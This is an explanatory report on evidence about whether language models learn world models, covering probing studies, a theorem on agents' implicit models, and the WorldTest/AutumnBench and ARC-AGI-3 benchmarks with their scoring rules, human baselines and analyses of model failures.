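The model could represent the new map alongside what it already knew. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the model's internal representations still showed the usual order of the week, and the next two showed the new ring. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

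But does the model need a map to do this? It could look for earlier appearances of the current word and copy whatever came next. Language models contain circuits called *induction heads* that do this. Park and colleagues compared the model with a simple form of copying, which succeeds once a word has appeared in the context. For n words and l random draws, the probability of this is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

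With 50 words and 50 draws, p is already 64%. The curve is steepest at the start, whereas the model improved slowly at first and then quickly. This mismatch rules out the simplest kind of copying, but a real copying circuit could need several examples before it works reliably. In March 2026, Andy Arditi argued that induction heads explain the whole result.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to settle the matter by giving the same model a mixture of walks on a grid and a ring. With equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. They also inserted activations from a run on the grid into a run on the ring that ended at the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's preference almost entirely to the grid, including for pairs of neighbors that had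 never appeared together in the ring text.

The evidence is less decisive than it sounds. The transplanted activations came from a run that had read a walk on the grid, so copying in that run could have supplied those neighbors. On the researchers' version of the energy measure, where lower is better, the ring's score rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, which is slightly worse but within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the model both copies and infers structure, which is plausible, but the case for copying is stronger.

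An experiment by Lepori and colleagues on four open models suggests the same thing. The models predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a reply, after a few formatting tokens. The map was equally clear in the activations in both cases. A copying circuit that depends on the immediately preceding word would fail in this way, because the reply comes right after a formatting token instead of a place on the grid.

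None of these studies looked inside a frontier model while it explored an environment. The largest model Lepori and colleagues probed has 27 billion parameters, and it read a finished walk without choosing where to go. Companies keep the weights of most frontier models private, so outside researchers have to judge these models by their actions and the notes they write.

### What success at many goals proves

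In principle, an agent's choices can be enough to recover its world model, without examining its activations. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent good at long chains of sub-goals must have its environment's rules encoded in its behavior. Their theorem assumes a fully visible state, a way to get from any state to any other, a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The maximum error in the recovered probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals.

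An unreliable version of the button in the corridor shows how the extraction works. Suppose a click opens the shut door 70% of the time. The agent's goal requires 50 clicks, with the door shut before each one. The agent can meet the goal either by having the door open at most k times or by having it open more than k times, and it must commit to one option with its first action. A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is 34 or lower, and "at most k" when k is 35 or higher. Its choice changes at k = 35, and 35 out of 50 is 70%, the probability that a click opens the door.

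The agent doesn't have to be very successful. For an event with a 50% probability, a perfect agent needs 51 sub-goals to bring the maximum error down to 0.1, while an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs 501. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If something happens 1% of the time, the maximum error for a perfect agent with 51 sub-goals is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

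Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. It also points out that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently. This makes the theorem less surprising, since an agent that can tell which outcome of an action is more likely must have information about the action's effects. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent uses this information to plan.

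It leaves even more open about novel environments. The theorem is about new goals in an environment where the agent is already competent, and the agents in the experiment had learned from recorded experience of that same environment. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge. Suppose a lamp in the corridor always lights up when the door opens. To reach any goal there, the agent only needs to know that the two go together. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp was opening the door or the door was switching on the lamp. An agent that enters a corridor for the first time may have no model of it, and the theorem puts no limit on how many actions the agent can take to build one.

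## 2025: exploring first, being questioned afterwards

A more direct way to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar environment is to let it explore freely and then question it, as in the corridor example. In 2025, Warrier and colleagues designed a protocol for this called WorldTest. Learners are scored only on what they do, so the protocol works equally well for people and for AI models whose weights are private.

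Game benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 usually score a player on winning, which mixes up learning the rules with using them to reach one particular goal. WorldTest separates the two by having the learner first explore without any reward. The learner can reset the environment to its starting state any number of times, and chooses when to move on to a test in a related environment with a stated objective.

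### Turning an environment into a question

The environment to explore is M = ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩. S, A and O are its possible states, actions and observations, T is the transition function, and Ω determines what the learner sees. Each type of test is a function τ:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here ξ is the specific query, M′ is the resulting challenge environment, R is the objective that scores the learner's behavior, and H is the number of steps allowed. In the corridor with the door and the button, τ could be "change one rule", and ξ could be "the door now stays open for two actions". The protocol picks ξ only after the learner finishes exploring.

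The learner knows τ in advance. A learner who expects to be asked to spot a changed rule can explore with that in mind, so the exploration has some purpose even though it earns no reward.

Warrier and colleagues call these questions *environment-level queries*, because the answers depend on the whole environment and not just on the part the learner saw. For example, you can't tell from a recording of someone walking down the corridor whether there is any way to open the door from the far side.

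AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in total. Most grids are 16 by 16 cells, and 19 of the worlds involve chance. The programs that define the worlds are 5 to 141 lines long. Some worlds simulate things like plant growth or sandcastles, and others borrow from known games such as Nim, so a model's general knowledge can help even though nobody tells it the rules.

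### A treasure hunt, tested three ways

One example is a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The player moves a gray probe with the arrow keys. There are three treasures at random positions below the top row. One is visible in gold, and each of the others appears only when the player clicks on its cell. The top row holds a blue bar, which is a distance sensor:

reading = smallest squared distance from the probe to a treasure + noise

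The noise is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. A reading of 0 lights one cell of the bar, a reading of 1 lights two, and so on up to five. The learner has to work all this out.

Suppose the visible treasure is in column 2, row 2 (counting from zero), and a hidden one is in column 1, row 4. The third treasure is too far away to matter. The probe starts in column 0, row 1, and the player presses "down" three times.

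| Row of the probe | Blue cells if the visible treasure were the only one | Blue cells with the hidden treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 3 |

The bar shrinks even though the probe is moving away from the only treasure in sight. A learner who has realized that the bar measures distance can conclude that something is hidden near the bottom left corner.

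In *masked-frame prediction*, the learner watches a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid, then picks from six options what the mask covers in the last frame. For example, a click might turn the hidden treasure gold. The mask then covers the two left columns while the recorded player presses "up" twice. The right option shows the probe two cells higher and the treasure still gold, so the learner has to know how the probe moves and that treasures stay revealed.

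*Change detection* puts the learner in a version of the environment where a rule changes partway through. For instance, once the player has revealed a hidden treasure, "down" might start to move the probe up. The learner has to identify the frame t* in which this first shows, defined as the first frame that would have been impossible under the old rules:

P(frames up to t* | actions) = 0, but P(frames up to t* − 1 | actions) > 0

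The sensor makes this harder, because an odd reading may just be noise. The researchers describe how a learner with a probabilistic model p̂ could deal with this. It would report a change at the first frame x for which

−log p̂(x | history) > κ × H(p̂)

The left side is the frame's surprise, H(p̂) is the average surprise expected under the model's predictions (their entropy, not the step limit H above), and κ is a threshold. When three readings are equally likely, each has a surprise of log 3, or about 1.1, and the entropy is the same. With κ = 2, none of them raises an alarm, but a frame with zero predicted probability always does.

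An answer of t*, or the frame just before it, scores 1. Anything earlier scores 0, and a late answer t scores

1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

An answer at twice t* therefore scores 0.71, and one at five times t* scores 0.25. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer is.

In *planning*, the learner sees the target colors for part of the grid and has to produce them, this time without resets. If the target shows the probe in the bottom right corner and the treasure in column 1, row 4, the learner needs to press "down" three times, press "right" four times and click once.

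### What people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and compared them with five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People saw a colored grid, while the models received each frame as rows of color words and could keep notes on a scratchpad. Across all tasks, people scored 90.2%, o3 27.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.4% and Qwen3 15.7%.

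These model scores are so low that a player with no understanding could match some of them. Guessing gets one masked frame in six right. The researchers also ran an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps, and it reached the planning target 39.9% of the time. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen3 scored above 26% on any of the three types of task. In change detection, random actions triggered the change 80% of the time, and a player who then picked a very late frame would score at least 0.2 each time. Averaged over the three task types, these strategies would score about 24%, though this is an estimate from the published figures and not something the researchers tested. The models may therefore have failed some planning tasks because they stopped too early, and not only because they misunderstood the rules.

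The human score needs even more caution, because it is the 80th percentile rather than the average. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the researchers chose that percentile to represent someone who takes the task seriously. On a problem scored as right or wrong, people get full marks if just five of the 20 succeed. Each model had one attempt per problem.

If o3 had a 27.5% chance of solving each problem, scoring it on the 80th percentile of 20 attempts would raise its result to roughly 70%. If it always solved the same 27.5% of problems and never the rest, its score wouldn't change. These are extremes, and the truth is probably in between. People very likely did better than the 2025 models, but the gap of more than 60 points exaggerates the difference between a typical person and a model.

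Changing the prompt made less difference. On 24 of the 129 tasks, the researchers tried other instructions, including a version with worked examples from the tutorial that people had seen. The best prompt varied by model, and scores usually changed by less than 10 points. That is too little to close the gap with people, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are only 8 points apart, so the ranking of models could easily depend on the prompt.

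The researchers also report that performance rose with computing cost in 25 of the 43 environments and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. They take this as a sign of reasoning limits that more computation can't overcome. The evidence is too weak for this conclusion, because they compared cheap models with expensive ones instead of giving the same model more time to think. Each problem was attempted only once, so luck could also have moved some environments from one group to the other. Many of the 18 were either so easy that a few random actions solved them or so hard that they needed long chains of reasoning, so a moderately better model had little chance to show an advantage.

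Models also did better in worlds that involve chance than in fully predictable ones, while people did equally well in both. The worlds with chance are harder to predict but have simpler programs, typically with three rules that respond to events such as a key press, compared with six in the predictable worlds.

The 2025 scores are no longer a good guide to what models can do. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which scored 39.9%, still far behind people. Models have improved a great deal since then, including on ARC-AGI-3. AutumnBench scores correlate with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (rank correlation 0.89). With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the strong coding models of late 2026 would do better still.

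A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at learning during exploration. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on the card game *Earthborne Rangers* and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The newer models were better from the start, and there was no sign that they learned more as they played. AutumnBench has no comparable score from before exploration, so we can't tell how much of Opus 4.6's advantage comes from what it learned while exploring.

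### Resets, waiting and wrong rules

While exploring, the models reset and waited much less than people did. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, or about 25% together. The paper gives inconsistent combined figures for the models, with under 7% for every model in one passage and 11.5% for o3 in another.

Waiting and resetting can both be very informative. In the corridor, a player who clicks the button and then waits can see whether the door shuts by itself. A player who resets can repeat the same moves with one change, which is a controlled experiment. People seem to have used resets in this way. Warrier and colleagues measured how much the sequence of actions after a reset overlapped with the one before it, and found an overlap of 0.637 for people and between 0.188 and 0.360 for the models. The models more often started over with something different, which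 makes it harder to tell which action caused a new result.

Comparing people and models on waiting is less fair. For people, the environment ran at three to eight frames per second whether or not they acted, so anyone who paused to think also saw what happened during a wait. The models had unlimited time, but the environment stood still until they chose an action, so they could learn what happens during a wait only by choosing to wait.

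Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one environment show how serious this problem could be. The environment, defined by a seven-line program, is a 16-by-16 grid with a single blue cell. Claude pressed "right", saw the cell move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. After trying the other keys, it settled on a stranger rule, that "left" moves the cell right and every other arrow moves it left. When the cell reached the edge and began to go back and forth, Claude recorded "inconsistent movement" and tried clicking on cells. Its notes list waiting as an available action but don't record Claude trying it during exploration.

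The test then showed a recording in which the player did nothing and the cell moved anyway. Claude wrote that this revealed "automatic downward movement/gravity!" A frame later it changed its explanation to an oscillation, then to a cycle, and then to a steady drift upward. The environment involves chance, and the cell was most likely moving at random all along, unaffected by the arrow keys. If Claude had waited for a turn or two during exploration, it would have seen that the cell moves by itself.

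Warrier and colleagues also found that models often failed to update their beliefs. In masked-frame prediction, the recording comes from the same environment the learner explored, so a frame that contradicts a learned rule means the rule was wrong. The models sometimes noticed such a contradiction and still used the old rule to answer. The researchers argue that models need better judgment about when to experiment and when to revise their beliefs, as well as better initial assumptions about how environments work. Claude's notes on the blue cell suggest a further problem. It repeatedly revised its explanation, but always to another fixed pattern, and it never considered chance.

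Counting actions also gives a rough picture of how well players adapt their exploration. People's exploration varied much more with the environment than the models' did. In one environment, people clicked an average of 75.7 different cells, compared with 7 to 23.3 for the five models. In another, people clicked one cell, and the models clicked between 2 and 11.3.

The researchers' own measure of whether exploration becomes more focused is less convincing. They take the entropy H of a player's recent actions in bits, convert it to a perplexity P = 2^H, and scale it by the number K of different actions in that stretch:

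normalized perplexity = (P − 1) / (K − 1)

People had lower values than the models, which the researchers interpret as more purposeful behavior. But the formula only measures how evenly a player spreads its actions. A player who clicks 20 different cells once each, perhaps at random, scores 1, the maximum. So does a player who alternates between "left" and "right", perhaps to test a rule.

None of this proves that people did better because of how they explored. They reset more and scored higher, but they also differed from the models in many other ways, including how they saw the grid. One could test the explanation by giving a model the record of a person's exploration and seeing whether its score rose.

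*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, though with AI explorers only. Various models explored text-based environments without being given a task. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks there using what each explorer had recorded. The researchers calculated

Δ = success rate with the exploration record − success rate without it

Because Qwen3-4B always did the tasks, differences in Δ reflect the quality of the exploration. Shallow or repetitive exploration could make Δ negative, meaning Qwen3-4B would have done better with no record. This supports the view that how a model explores matters, not just how well it reasons afterward. The size of the effect may be specific to small models, since a stronger model might recognize a useless record and ignore it.

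## March 2026: games without instructions

ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on March 25, 2026. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". Unlike a learner in WorldTest, a player has to discover the objective, and every exploratory action counts against the score.

### Playing ls20

One of the public games is called ls20. ARC Prize uses four-character codes as names to avoid hinting at how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colors, and can press four arrow keys. Other games use up to five keys, an undo button, or clicks on any of the 4,096 cells.

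A person sees the grid as a picture, while a model receives it as text. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to reply. The model answers with the name of an action, such as ACTION1, and for a click it adds two coordinates from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize.

The first level of ls20 has a map with a door and a key whose shape doesn't match the door. Another object on the map changes the key's shape, and the player completes the level by bringing a matching key to the door. A bar shows how many steps are left, and the level restarts when they run out. The second level adds pellets that refill the bar, and the third gives the key a color as well as a shape. In the 2025 version, the player could see only part of the map by the eighth and last level. The released version has seven levels.

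*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the benchmark targets, and ls20 requires all of them:

- *Exploration*: pressing keys and approaching objects to see what happens.
- *Modeling*: working out, for example, that one of the objects changes the key.
- *Goal-setting*: deciding that the door is worth reaching, although nobody has said so.
- *Planning and execution*: finding a route that passes the shape-changing object first and reaches the door before the steps run out.

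Nothing in the game changes between actions, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score. It can also restart a level at any time, but Rodionov notes that a reset counts as an action and never returns the player to an earlier level. For example, a player confused on level 5 can't go back to level 1 to run a simple experiment.

### What search achieved in 2025

ARC Prize tried out this format in summer 2025 with three public games, including ls20, and three private ones. It used the private games to judge a 30-day competition between AI agents. The agents that completed the most levels understood very little about the games. These are four of the results on the private games from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025):

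| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the states it has visited and learns which ones lead to progress | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Searches a map of states without learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writes code to play the game | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

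*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) explains how Explore It Till You Solve It works. The agent divides each frame into patches of a single color, hides the bar that counts steps, and treats the rest of the picture as the state. For each state, it records which actions it has tried and where they led. If the current state has a promising action that it hasn't tried, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it follows known moves to the nearest state that has one. When no known state has an untried promising action, it lowers its standard for what counts as promising. In games with clicks, it starts with the patches that look most like buttons.

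In eight-hour runs, this agent completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. It would have done better in the competition if a bug hadn't sometimes made it reset the game repeatedly.

By this report's definition, the agent barely has a world model. It remembers the result of every action it has tried, but has no mechanisms from which to predict the result of a new one. That is why it did badly from the third level of ls20 onward. If the key can have four shapes and four colors, each position on the map can occur in 16 states. The agent has to explore each of these separately, while a player who understands the game only has to add a rule about color.

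GPT-4.1 did no better than random play. Rudakov and colleagues report that, with every agent limited to 4,000 actions per game, random play completed six levels of the private games and the GPT-4.1 agent completed five. The GPT-4.1 result comes from a single run, so the one-level difference doesn't show that the model was worse than random play.

The GPT-4.1 agent outscored two agents that completed more than twice as many levels, because it used far fewer actions. ARC Prize ranked the preview entries by levels completed, but made efficiency part of the main score for the full benchmark.

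### Making the games harder to solve by luck

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too vulnerable to random search, so it tested the later games against random play before accepting them. One of its tools maps a level much as Rudakov's agent does, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action. ARC Prize uses this map to calculate or estimate how often random play would complete the level, and sets the limit at 1 in 10,000.

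Random play wins the first level of ls20 1 time in 355, which is well over the limit. ARC Prize presumably allows this because the opening levels are meant as easy tutorials. The check also doesn't stop a systematic search, which doesn't waste actions on repetition, so only the efficiency score discourages that approach.

The designers had to give each game at least six levels and several mechanics, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. ARC Prize discouraged games that only scale up or speed up a single mechanic. Each game should take a person no more than about 20 minutes. These rules add to the restriction to core knowledge priors and the test of whether one short program could solve two games.

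Of the 135 games, 25 are public. As with ARC-AGI-2, the rest are split between a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a private set for the competition, with 55 games each. Both sets are harder than the public one for people and AI, and they mostly use mechanics that don't appear in it. The different mechanics are meant to avoid the similarity between public and hidden tasks that ARC Prize suspects helped models on its earlier puzzles.

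ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. To show how little these scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

### How the score works

The score is called *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), and it compares the player's action count on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the player completes the level in a actions, the level score is

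S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the player doesn't complete scores zero. Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If a game has n levels and the player completes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + ... + k) / (1 + ... + n), (1 × S₁ + ... + n × Sₙ) / (1 + ... + n) )

The first fraction is a cap, so a player can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average of E over all games.

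Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and an agent completes three of them in 10, 20 and 40 actions.

| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 1.6875 |

The agent scores 1.6875/15, or 11.25%, below its cap of 6/15, or 40%. It completed 60% of the levels. Without squaring, its score would be 18.3%.

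ARC Prize squares the ratio because otherwise an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which ARC Prize considers too generous. Squaring also gives brute force almost no credit. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the score penalizes below-human performance so heavily that it is informative mainly near human level.

This criticism of how the score treats weaker players is fair. In a six-level game, an agent that takes three times the baseline to complete every level scores 11.1%. An agent that completes the first two levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 14.3%, even though it has almost certainly worked out fewer of the game's rules.

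The paper is inconsistent about the 1.15 limit. Its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The scoring code squares first and then applies the limit, according to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), *OPINE-World* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026), three papers on agents for these games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also says that a level can earn at most 1.15. So an agent that finishes a level in 8 actions, against a baseline of 10, scores 1.15.

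The limit only affects players who beat the baseline, but it changes the meaning of a perfect score. Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of the five-level game in 8 actions each and the last in 11. Its weighted average is 104.2%, which the cap reduces to 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that an AI with a score of 100% has matched or beaten the baseline on every level. Under the current rules this isn't quite true, because an agent can make up for falling slightly short of the baseline on one level by beating it on others.

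To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It argues that this makes a negligible difference because such a slow agent could earn at most 4% of the marks for that level. But the agent also loses the chance to play the later levels. In a five-level game, an agent that needs 60 actions on level 2, where the baseline is 10, and plays the other four levels at human speed would score 87% without the cutoff but only 6.7% with it. Models that did not understand the game at all would have gained little from more time. The cutoff is more of a problem for an agent that learns slowly at first and then understands the game.

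The scoring rules have also changed. ARC Prize (2026) dates the squaring and the level weights to March 9, about two weeks before the launch. At launch, the baseline was the second-best person's performance on each level, and the maximum score per level was 1. On April 14, the baseline became the median person's performance and the maximum rose to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026).

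ARC Prize gave two reasons for the April changes. First, an unlucky early choice on at least one level could make the best action count impossible to achieve, and the old baseline was so strict that this could dominate a player's score. Second, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't score 100%, even by easily beating it on every other level.

The new baseline makes scores from before and after April 14 hard to compare. *Workspace Optimization* reports that the combined baseline for 15 games ARC Prize republished that day rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, or 11.3%. Because of the squaring, if a level's baseline rises by 11.3%, an agent scores about 24% more on it for the same play, unless it reaches the limit.

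### What people can do

The baselines come from members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games, apparently to collect the bonus on easy ones. The payment rewarded finishing a game, so people had little reason to save actions. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored, so they have no indication that efficiency matters either.

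According to the paper's abstract, humans can solve 100% of the games and frontier models score below 1%, but these numbers measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed every level. The models' figure is an average efficiency score. To hold models to the same standard as people, ARC Prize would have had to report the share of games that models completed in at least two out of ten attempts.

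ARC Prize has published how people did on each public game. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, and 6 of 13 solved ls20. Only 2 of 14 solved bp35, and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. ARC Prize replies that its claim was always about whether people can solve the games, and that typically five or more did. Five or more people solved the game in 16 of the 25 public games.

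The baseline represents better-than-average play because it includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks these people by action count and uses the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two counts, and the 12 others who tried the game don't affect it.

OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that human testers score 48% on average on the public games. momom2 had estimated 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs, with help from Claude. OpenAI's figure is better because it uses records of individual games. The average on the semi-private games is probably lower, since those games are harder for people too, but ARC Prize has not published it.

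This makes "100%" a misleading label for human performance, but it doesn't account for the whole gap between people and the models of March 2026. Even if the average person scored only 20% on the semi-private games, that would be 40 times the best model's score.

### The first scores and the dispute over harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize tested four models on the semi-private games with no tools and only a minimal harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original scores, and the April version of the paper updates them.

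| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 (Beta) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The models' ranking changed between the two versions, but the differences in score are too small to say which model was best. The new scoring rules can't explain all of the changes, because GPT-5.4's score fell, and a more lenient baseline or a higher maximum can't lower a score. ARC Prize may have run the models again or used new versions of the games.

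Squaring can't have been the main reason the scores were so low. An agent that uses more than five times the baseline has to stop, so squaring divides the score for a completed level by at most five. Without squaring, Opus 4.6 would have scored at most 2.5%.

The level weights could also hide how many levels a model completed. In a six-level game, a player who completes only the first level, at human speed, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% could therefore mean that it completed the first level at human speed in about a tenth of such games, or that it completed the first level of every game, a sixth of all levels, in about three times the baseline. Finding out what models are doing requires looking at recordings of individual games, as ARC Prize later did in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

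Better software around the model greatly improved its results on some games. Before the launch, ARC Prize worked with researchers at Duke University who built a harness using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness lets the model write Python code to search and process its history, so it doesn't have to fit every past frame into its context window. With the harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people.

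ARC Prize then took harnesses developed using those three games and tested them on the full public set, which the harness developers had not seen. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. It scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness.

One of the paper's two conclusions is that the text format can't be what prevents models from playing, because Opus 4.6 played TR87 very well in that format. This is convincing for TR87, but other games may be much harder to read as text, and ARC Prize hasn't reported how well people play from the text alone.

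The other conclusion is that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to games its developers haven't seen. The TR87 result is evidence against this. The Decoder calls TR87 a known environment, but according to the paper, it isn't one of the three games the researchers had. If that's right, the harness worked almost perfectly on one new game and failed on another. That suggests it helps with some kinds of games and not others, which is a weaker claim than the paper makes.

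The company Symbolica got a similar improvement with a different harness, in which one model plans and delegates the play to other models that report back in short summaries. Symbolica (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with this harness, at a cost of $1,005, compared with 0.25% and $8,900 for Opus 4.6 alone. The 0.25% matches the official semi-private score, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. The difference between the sets is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official setup.

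ARC Prize accepts that harnesses can raise scores and lists such results on a separate community leaderboard. It keeps them off the official leaderboard because it wants to measure what a model can do in situations nobody prepared it for. A developer who knows the games can build good strategies into the harness, so the score partly measures the developer's intelligence. ARC Prize's human testers had no preparation or tools, so it thinks a generally intelligent AI should be able to manage without them too. The Decoder quotes Chollet making a similar argument, that a general intelligence shouldn't need people to write special instructions for each new task.

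momom2 compares the ban to forbidding models to write out their reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. The paper partly concedes the point. It notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as an external technique before OpenAI built it into o1, and expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models in the same way.

The strength of ARC Prize's case depends on what a harness adds. We learn nothing about the model from a program that replays human moves. The Duke researchers developed their harness on ARC games, but its main feature lets the model look things up in its own history, which would be useful for almost any long task.

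## Spring 2026: what the records of failed games showed

A score below 1% doesn't show why a model failed, so ARC Prize reviewed recordings of the games. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on May 1, 2026, covers 160 recordings of two models that were new at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the official setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The recordings, however, are of the public games, and they pair each action with the model's *reasoning trace*, the written record of its reasoning as it acts.

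ARC Prize first wrote a winning strategy for each game as an answer key. It then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the traces with these strategies and look for where the models went wrong. The agents next looked for patterns across each model's games, then across both models, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's post gives examples of the patterns but doesn't count them, so it is good evidence that these failures happened but weaker evidence of how common they were.

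### What went wrong in the games

The most common pattern ARC Prize found was that the model saw what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and must recreate a picture shown in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that ACTION3 rotates the container, and by step 6 it had seen ACTION5 pour paint. But it never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then pour, and it scored 0%.

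In cn04, the player has to fit shapes together. At step 23, Opus found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which is the right way to play. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row for a sign of progress. It scored 0% here too.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 on ls20, a game about matching a key to a door. GPT-5.5 wrote that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top", referring to a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The article argues that this assumption made progress impossible, but the quote is tentative and so is weak evidence for that conclusion. ARC Prize bases its own claim on what the models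 did next. They wasted actions testing ideas from the wrong game.

Players who compare a new game with a familiar one can still win. Liu and colleagues found such analogies in 37 of 144 games that people won (25.7%) and in 26 of 119 that AI agents won (21.8%). One agent compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire, and another understood FT09 through the puzzle Lights Out. An analogy is an easy first guess, but it becomes a problem when the player keeps it after evidence from the game contradicts it.

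ARC Prize also found that a model could win a level without learning the game. Opus won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleports the active character. The error didn't matter there, but the second level requires the player to match shapes and push them. Opus turned its theory into "click each target to fill it," never recovered, and scored 2.04% on the game.

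ARC Prize puts ar25 under the same heading, but it is a different kind of failure, because Opus had the right idea and didn't hold on to it. By step 4, Opus had inferred that movements in this game are mirrored, and it won the first level with that theory. On the second level, at step 227, it discovered that the mirror's axis can move. It then made up rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and it scored 0.15%.

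The ka59 failure shows that a win can be weak evidence for a theory. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a similar case with a different model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In the first level of ls20, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key so that it matched the goal. The model thought it had collected the plus. The goal would open under either explanation, so walking to it and winning couldn't show which was right.

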